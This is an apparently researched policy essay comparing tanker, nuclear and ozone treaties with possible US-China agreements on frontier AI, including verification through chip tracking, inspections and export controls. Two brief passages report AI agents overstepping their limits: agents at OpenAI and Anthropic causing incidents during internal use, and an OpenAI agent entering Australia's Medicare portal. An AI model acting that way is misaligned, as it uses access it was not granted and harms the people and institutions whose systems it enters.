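The United States went beyond enforcing existing treaties. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 37,000 tonnes of oil. In August 1990 Congress passed a law requiring tankers to have double hulls, in which a second wall of steel separates the oil from the sea. The law applied to any tanker calling at American ports, whatever its flag. New tankers had to comply almost immediately, and owners had to retire older ones in stages from 1995 to 2015.

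Three months after the law passed, the US government proposed a worldwide rule to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency. In March 1992 the IMO adopted one for large tankers ordered after 6 July 1993. Existing tankers could keep their single hulls until they were up to 30 years old. The IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that shipyards lacked the capacity to convert them all at once.

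The proposal got much of its influence from the American market. The United States imported more oil than any other country, so few owners would have ordered a new tanker that could not go there. A tanker also has the same hull in every port, so it meets Bradford's condition that companies cannot vary the product by market. Other coastal countries had reason to want a worldwide rule, because without one owners could have sent their single-hulled tankers to those countries instead.

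That risk remained while the international schedule was slower than the American one. The IMO sped up its schedule after the single-hulled Erika sank, and again after the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002. The two sets of rules became similar, but the United States kept its own law, partly because the IMO accepts another tanker design as equal to a double hull, as Marine Link reports.

Double hulls cannot take credit for most of the improvement in tanker safety. ITOPF counts spills of more than 700 tonnes:

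| Decade | Average number of large spills a year |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 |
| 1980s | 9.4 |
| 1990s | 7.7 |
| 2000s | 3.2 |
| 2010s | 1.8 |

The largest fall in large spills came before either double-hull rule. It also began before the Paris agreement took effect in July 1982, with spills dropping from 32 in 1979 to 13 in 1980 and 7 in 1981. Ships carried less oil during the recession of the early 1980s, which may explain part of that drop. The fall after 2000 fits the spread of double hulls better, but port inspections and oil companies' own checks had also become stricter by then. The US law gave owners another reason to be careful by making them pay more for spills. *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (National Academies, 1998) reports that separating these causes was difficult, partly because many of the measures were so new.

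### Soviet-designed reactors after Chernobyl

Countries could keep unsafe ships out of their ports, but they had no such control over a reactor in another country. The Soviet RBMK reactor differed from most Western reactors in ways that made an accident more likely and more harmful. These reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Most Western reactors use water as both moderator and coolant, so the reaction slows if the water boils off. An RBMK uses graphite as the moderator and water only as the coolant. At low power, losing water made the reaction speed up. The control rods meant to stop the reaction had graphite tips, which could briefly increase it. RBMKs also lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors.

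Weak Soviet oversight made these flaws more dangerous. Engineers noticed the problem with the control rods in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody fixed it or properly warned the operators of other RBMKs. The Soviet regulator had neither the independence nor the power to insist on a fix. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish nuclear plant that day. In Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres away, fallout led to restrictions on selling sheep that lasted until 2012 for some farmers.

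Governments responded with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in June 1994. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office on the draft treaty, explains that the treaty treats safety as each country's own responsibility. It sets general principles, such as having an independent regulator, but no binding technical standards. Members meet regularly to review each other's reports on their reactors. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls this review "non-coercive" in *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, and members face no penalty for a poor report.

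The treaty's drafters made it lenient partly so that countries with Soviet-designed reactors would join. That worked, and the convention now has 98 members, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Russia and Ukraine are among them. But this leniency meant that no member had to close a reactor. The convention has also been hard to strengthen. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to limit the release of radiation from reactors, but in 2015 the members could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

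The EU had more influence over countries that wanted to join it. It required three of them to close eight Soviet-designed reactors:

| Country | Reactors | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Four at Kozloduy | 2002 and 2006 |
| Lithuania | Two at Ignalina, both RBMKs | 2004 and 2009 |
| Slovakia | Two at Bohunice | 2006 and 2008 |

Closing Ignalina was expensive for Lithuania, which had got more than two-thirds of its electricity from the plant and afterwards had to import most of what it used. The EU helped pay for the closures, but the main reward was membership. The condition for joining was also blunt, since it required Bulgaria to close two Kozloduy reactors that Bulgaria argued it had already made safe enough to keep.

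The EU's membership condition led to far more reactor closures than the convention did. Peer review may have improved regulators in ways that are harder to count, and it covers countries that will never join the EU. Russia still runs RBMKs, although its engineers changed the fuel and control rods after the Chernobyl accident to make the reactors more stable. Ukraine was not close to joining the EU either, but it closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, after Western governments had promised money for the closure and for other energy projects. Peer review has not led to a comparable closure without an offer of money or EU membership.

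### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. As the OECD points out, a tonne of these chemicals does the same damage wherever it is released. Any country could therefore keep using CFCs and still benefit when others stopped.

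The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Countries that ratified early would therefore not have to cut their use while most others did nothing.

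Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) also restricts trade with countries that stay out. Members had to stop trading CFCs with them, and later importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could escape the ban by proving that it met the same limits, as Brack explains in *Trade and the Montreal Protocol*. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to attract members or to stop CFC factories from moving to countries without limits. A trade ban can do both, because a factory that moves to such a country loses its customers in the member countries.

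Suppose ten countries trade CFC products with each other, and each pair's trade is worth 1 point to each side. Joining the treaty costs a country 3 points, after allowing for the small benefit it gets from its own cuts. A member also loses its trade with every outsider, while an outsider loses its trade with every member. (The numbers are invented.)

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
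|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 7 |
| 9 of 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 9 |

A country does better outside the treaty when only three of the other nine have joined, but better inside once seven have. Each new member makes staying out worse for the rest, so the treaty can stall with few members or grow until nearly every country belongs. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators avoided stalling partly because the countries that used most of the CFCs were ready to join early.

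Despite the trade ban, China and India, which expected to need far more refrigerators, stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had largely caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals in poorer countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, a fund that covered 2 of the 3 points would make joining worthwhile once six other countries had joined, instead of seven. Poorer countries also had about ten more years to comply, by which time the substitutes were cheaper and better tested.

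Every country in the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. It is hard to know how much the ban on trade with non-members contributed, because if the threat of a ban persuades a country to join, the ban is never applied to it. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) notes that treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also contain trade rules for non-members, and it suggests considering such rules for a treaty on plastic pollution.

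### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

By 2010 no country was allowed to produce CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, for ordinary use. Old foam and refrigerators would go on leaking it, but total emissions should have kept falling. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had started rising several years earlier.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and these spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the pollution had travelled. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, most of it came from around the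 provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that eastern China's annual emissions rose by about 7,000 tonnes between 2008–12 and 2014–17, which was 40% to 60% of the estimated global rise. Stations elsewhere found no similar increase, but they did not cover the whole world, so the source of the rest remained uncertain.

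Atmospheric measurements could show which region the emissions came from, but not which factory. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that the study could not identify the industry responsible. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories.

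The emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that the region released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, no more than before 2013. The other members did not impose trade sanctions on China. Public evidence and Chinese enforcement seem to have been enough, perhaps because the government gained little from small companies that broke its law.

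The case is only partly reassuring, because the illegal production went on for years before scientists located it. The Conversation (2019) points out that the monitoring network had gaps, so a similar violation elsewhere might have gone unnoticed for longer. If the factories had been part of a secret state programme, the government would have had less reason to close them.

### What the stricter countries could withhold

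The cases differ most in how much compliance cost and in what a country or company stood to lose by refusing.

| Case | What the stricter side could withhold | How visible violations were | Who had to change | Cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Entry to ports | High for ships that call at ports, low for others | Thousands of owners and dozens of registries | Repairs, and later a more expensive hull |
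| Reactors | EU membership and money | High for the type of reactor, lower for how staff ran it | Three candidate countries and Ukraine | Very high for Lithuania |
| Ozone | Trade in CFCs and products that contained them | Low at the factory, but large emissions showed up within years | A few large chemical companies, then nearly every government | Fairly low once substitutes were ready |

Lithuania shows that countries can comply with safety rules even when doing so requires a major sacrifice. It gave up its main source of electricity because it wanted EU membership more. The nuclear convention provided almost no benefits that could be withheld from its members, so it relied on requests to improve. Having few participants also helps, but port inspections worked reasonably well with thousands of shipowners because a few regions controlled the ports that most of them needed.

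Frontier AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few major producers. But violations would be harder to detect, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Whether governments could copy these designs for AI therefore depends partly on finding other ways to check compliance.

The cost of a ban may be a larger difference. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and customers hardly noticed which kind their refrigerator contained. The biggest CFC producers could also expect to sell the substitutes, so a ban threatened their business less than it seemed to. But if a rule stops a developer from building a more powerful AI model, there may be no safe product that customers and armies can buy to do the same work.

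This objection applies mainly to limits on development. A developer that has to test its models or protect them from theft can still sell them, so these requirements are more like port inspections than a ban. Safeguards can also become cheaper after governments require them. CFC producers warned that substitutes would be expensive, but developed them faster once they knew that everyone would have to switch. A common rule might similarly encourage AI developers to find cheaper safeguards, though these may not exist.

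Shipowners who skipped repairs and foam makers who used CFC-11 saved money, but neither could hope for the lasting dominance that some officials expect from superintelligence. A government that hopes for such dominance might accept losing access to ports and markets, or its membership in a group of allies, to achieve it.

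## Agreements that could hold rivals to a common standard

A government that hopes superintelligence will bring it dominance is more likely to slow down if it believes its rival will hold back. An agreement on frontier AI therefore has to change what each government expects the other to do, as well as what each would gain by cheating.

### How confident a state must be

Suppose states A and B can each hold back or race. (The numbers are invented.)

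| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 4, B 4 | A −1, B 3 |
| A races | A 3, B −1 | A 1, B 1 |

This is a trust game, since A does best by matching B. If p is the chance that B holds back, A expects 5p − 1 from holding back and 2p + 1 from racing. Holding back pays when

5p − 1 > 2p + 1, which gives p > 2/3

A must therefore be more than 67% sure of B. Changing the payoffs changes how sure it must be:

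| Change | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| A learns quickly that B is racing, so holding back alone scores 0 instead of −1 | 50% |
| Other countries cut trade with a state that races alone, which then scores 2 instead of 3 | 50% |
| Both of these changes | 33% |
| A larger prize, so racing alone scores 3.8 | 91% |
| A still larger prize, so racing alone scores 4.5 | No confidence is enough |

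Even imperfect inspections can give a state enough confidence to hold back. Suppose state A thinks there is a 50% chance that state B is secretly racing, so A would race too. A would hold back if it were at least two-thirds sure that B was doing the same. Inspectors then visit B, and they catch a secret racer 60% of the time and never accuse an innocent state. If they find nothing, the chance that B is holding back rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%, which is enough for A to hold back. If A had started out only 20% sure that B was holding back, the inspectors would need to catch at least 87.5% of secret racers.

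A state can also reassure its rival by passing laws that bind its own companies. In September 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules work on American developers, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A federal law with fines would be better evidence than the voluntary White House Accord. But a government that fears falling behind will be reluctant to pass such a law before its rival does.

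### Commitments that start only when others join

Neither side has to go first if a commitment takes effect only once both have made it. In the example, A scores 4 if both states sign. If B refuses, the agreement never starts, both race, and A scores 1. A also scores 1 if it refuses, so signing cannot leave it worse off. The Montreal Protocol similarly required a minimum number of members before it took effect.

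A conditional start solves the problem of joining even if racing alone would score 4.5, because a state that refuses to sign also releases its rival from the agreement. But at that score, a state would gain by cheating once the agreement has started, so the states still need inspections and penalties.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let developers train models above a certain size only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models, the companies' security and their management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Two governments that disagree about the danger could both sign, since the one that thinks disaster unlikely would not expect a pause.

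The treaty would then depend on tests that both governments accept. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who notes that a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Two rivals could therefore disagree about whether the same result justifies a pause. Righetti suggests designing tests to settle such disagreements, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

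Miotti and Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, this rule would stop development, whereas a rule requiring auditors to prove danger would let it continue.

The wording of a limit can also leave a gap. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union closed the gap in 1979. An AI treaty could have a similar weakness if it limited only the computing power used in a model's initial training, because developers also use computing power to improve models afterwards.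 Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include this later computing power.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. A country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them. The proposal follows the example of international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering (GovAI, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*).

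Certified countries could ban imports of goods made using AI from an uncertified country at any point in the supply chain. In a stronger version, a country would have to write this ban into its own law to be certified. Each new member would then make it more expensive for other countries to stay out, as the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol did.

The import ban would reach developers that a rule on AI sales cannot. A Chinese developer with no customers in Europe can ignore a European rule on selling models. But if Chinese carmakers used its model to design their cars, those carmakers could lose their European sales and would have a reason to press their government for better rules.

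Customs officers would struggle to enforce such a ban, because a car looks the same whichever AI model helped design it. They could block all goods of a certain kind from an uncertified country, but that would also punish companies that had never used the model. If the United States or China refused certification, the other members would have to give up much of their trade with one of the world's two largest economies, and many would probably make exceptions. Certification therefore seems better suited to bringing in smaller countries after the United States and China have agreed.

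The proposal also covers only civilian AI. A government could hold a certificate and still build dangerous systems for its army or intelligence agencies, which is what a rival would fear most.

### Finding and tracking AI chips

An agreement is easier to check if it limits something physical. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for checking compliance start with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors would have to monitor the chips they know about, track every new one, and find any that a country has hidden.

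New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at these companies' factories could follow each chip to the data centre where it will run. If this tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no country can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

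Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. But it has matched only about 3 million chips, 15% of the total, to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. About 1.1 million of the chips not traced to a company have Chinese owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

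Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. A data centre's size is usually measured in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers, which are unusual on a building that small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
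| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

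Stricter agreements need better inspections, because a hidden site gives a cheater a larger advantage when rivals are more restricted. If each H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ in a little over nine months. With 100,000 chips, the higher threshold would also take about a month. Such a site could put its owner in the lead if everyone else had stopped training. It would help a cheater much less under an agreement that required only tests and audits, because rivals would still be training on far larger systems.

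Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with fewer chips each year. A chip limit that covers dangerous models today will therefore have to fall over time, until the sites that exceed it are too small for inspectors to find.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors find a data centre, they must determine whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. They could station staff there, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared training job to see whether the results match.

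Several recent papers test ways to check how AI chips are being used without reading a company's secrets. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a program that looks for undeclared training in the data that chips report about their own activity, and claims the best results so far. But a rival could suspect that the chip's reports are false. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses separate sensors to measure the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws. Its recordings include training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

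Each side may also fear that the other has tampered with the inspectors' equipment or is using it to spy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. All of this is still research, and a method that works on one kind of chip in a laboratory may fail in a data centre whose owner has months to find ways around it.

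A simpler approach is to make forbidden work difficult. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, while serving customers requires less speed, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its inspection body limit those connections. If the body still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Switching them off would be very reliable but very expensive for companies that use the same chips to serve customers.

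The hardest activity to check is the use of a model inside the company that built it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused their incidents during such use, and developers can also use internal models to speed up AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could rule out forbidden research only if they monitored nearly every group of chips in the world. Users could also disguise the research as permitted work. Evaluators inside the companies, which Amodei has proposed, could see more than sensors detect, but a rival government would have to trust them or send its own.

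| What an agreement might limit | How well inspectors could check it now |
|---|---|
| Production of new chips | Well, if the few manufacturers and their governments cooperate |
| Training at large known sites | Fairly well with inspectors there, less well with sensors alone |
| Training at hidden sites | Fairly well above 10 MW if nobody conceals the site, poorly below that |
| Use of models inside companies | Poorly |

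### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, told Fox News in September that nobody could verify whether China kept a promise on AI. He contrasted this with nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

Sacks is right that no system to verify an AI agreement exists today. To verify one, Chinese and American officials would both have to let foreigners into data centres that their companies and armed forces consider sensitive. Koopmanschap and Barten, who published their study two months before Sacks spoke, did not examine how the two countries would check each other, or whether law, business or national pride would get in the way. They also left open what should happen after inspectors catch a violation.

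But their findings do not support the claim that verification is impossible. A large data centre is easier to see than a Soviet weapons laboratory was, and the chips come from a handful of factories outside China. Barten also helped write the proposal for a conditional treaty, so he has a reason to want verification to work. That makes the pair's doubts about hidden sites more credible and their optimism about monitoring known sites less credible.

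Sacks's comparison with the Cold War also supports his opponents' case. The two superpowers could count each other's missile silos from satellites, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for two decades. A site with 100,000 chips is more like a silo, because it is much harder to hide than a laboratory-sized site with 100 chips. The United States could therefore check a Chinese promise about very large training runs much better than a promise about research. Its inspectors would not have to catch every violation, but a government as distrustful as Sacks would need them to catch most.

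### Chip export controls as leverage

American limits on chip exports make the United States more willing to hold back and China less willing. If China has fewer chips, the United States has less to lose when China breaks a promise. If this raised the American score for holding back alone from −1 to 0 in the trust game, the United States would need to be only 50% sure that China will hold back, instead of 67%. A larger lead would also give American developers more time for tests.

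For China, an agreement that left the controls in place could mean accepting second place permanently. If this cut the value of mutual restraint to China from 4 to 3.2, China would have to be 91% sure that America was holding back before holding back itself. Below 3, no assurance would be enough. China might then take more risks to catch up, as the weaker state does in one outcome of Roussel and colleagues' model. Nobody appears to have measured whether the controls have made Chinese developers less careful.

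The controls have not ended talks so far. When Amodei argued in September for keeping them, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But Xi Jinping still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November change, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also the lead American official on relations with China. But the talks require little of China, and it might be less willing to continue them if the United States sought real limits on Chinese AI.

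The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections. They would have to be better than the H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, because Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it develops its own chips. He thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, better American chips would still be a valuable reward.

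That leverage will shrink as China's own chips improve. Inspectors will also find chips harder to track, because Chinese chips need not pass through TSMC's factories. The controls could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify by encouraging China to build its own supply. The United States could limit this damage by selling China chips only for data centres open to inspectors, and stopping sales if China shut the inspectors out. China would gain computing power and a reason not to cheat, but the American lead would be smaller.

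### Research that rivals could share

Rivals can also work together on making AI safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the dangers of doing so. Joint research might make AI more capable in general or help the rival more than one's own side. It might also reveal secrets or let a partner plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

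These dangers are greater in some areas of safety research than in others. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and a better product, so sharing improvements to that method could help a rival compete. Tests of whether a model can help build nuclear or biological weapons draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues find that shared safety protocols and ways to verify agreements are better suited to cooperation. Neither requires a developer to reveal how it builds its best models.

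The United States has helped a rival in this way before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. The two countries later worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements.

Joint work on verification is especially useful because engineers from both sides would understand the sensors, so neither country would have to rely on equipment the other had designed alone. The engineers could start before their governments agreed on any limit. Chinese and American researchers already know each other. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

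### What the United States and China have agreed

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Chinese officials say after a summit in Beijing that the two countries will pursue a dialogue on AI |
| July 2026 | China launches a world AI organisation with 29 founding members |
| September 2026 | The White House announces a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
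| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent |

The September announcement followed Xi's visit to Washington. The White House said the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The announcement did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

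In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue between the US and China as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. The dialogue could save time in an emergency. Australia waited twelve weeks to hear that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. A government that knew what it had to report, and how soon, could have warned Australia earlier. The US and China have published no such rules for their dialogue.

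The Shenzhen understanding is even less definite. Bessent described it on American television after the leaders met on 19 November, but it appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version would allow AI to make many smaller decisions alone. Without a text, nobody can tell which version Xi accepted.

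Leaders can put such promises in writing. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war "must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to be involved.

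China also wants a wider forum. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization includes Russia and Pakistan, and Xi has asked the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, to help speed up the creation of a global framework for AI. Some observers told the Associated Press that the organisation was a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works with Japan, Britain and Australia on AI supply chains. The United States is unlikely to accept rules from a Chinese-led body. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September deal that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in November that both he and Xi wanted regulations, but he has also opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

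None of the steps the two countries have taken limits how large a model a developer may train, how quickly it may improve one, or what it may do with a model internally. None requires a test before release or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued before the September summit that a formal agreement was not needed at first, and that the leaders could make later talks easier just by acknowledging the risks to both countries. Trump and Xi have now acknowledged those risks, but neither government has gained much new evidence of what the other is doing. The two leaders are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
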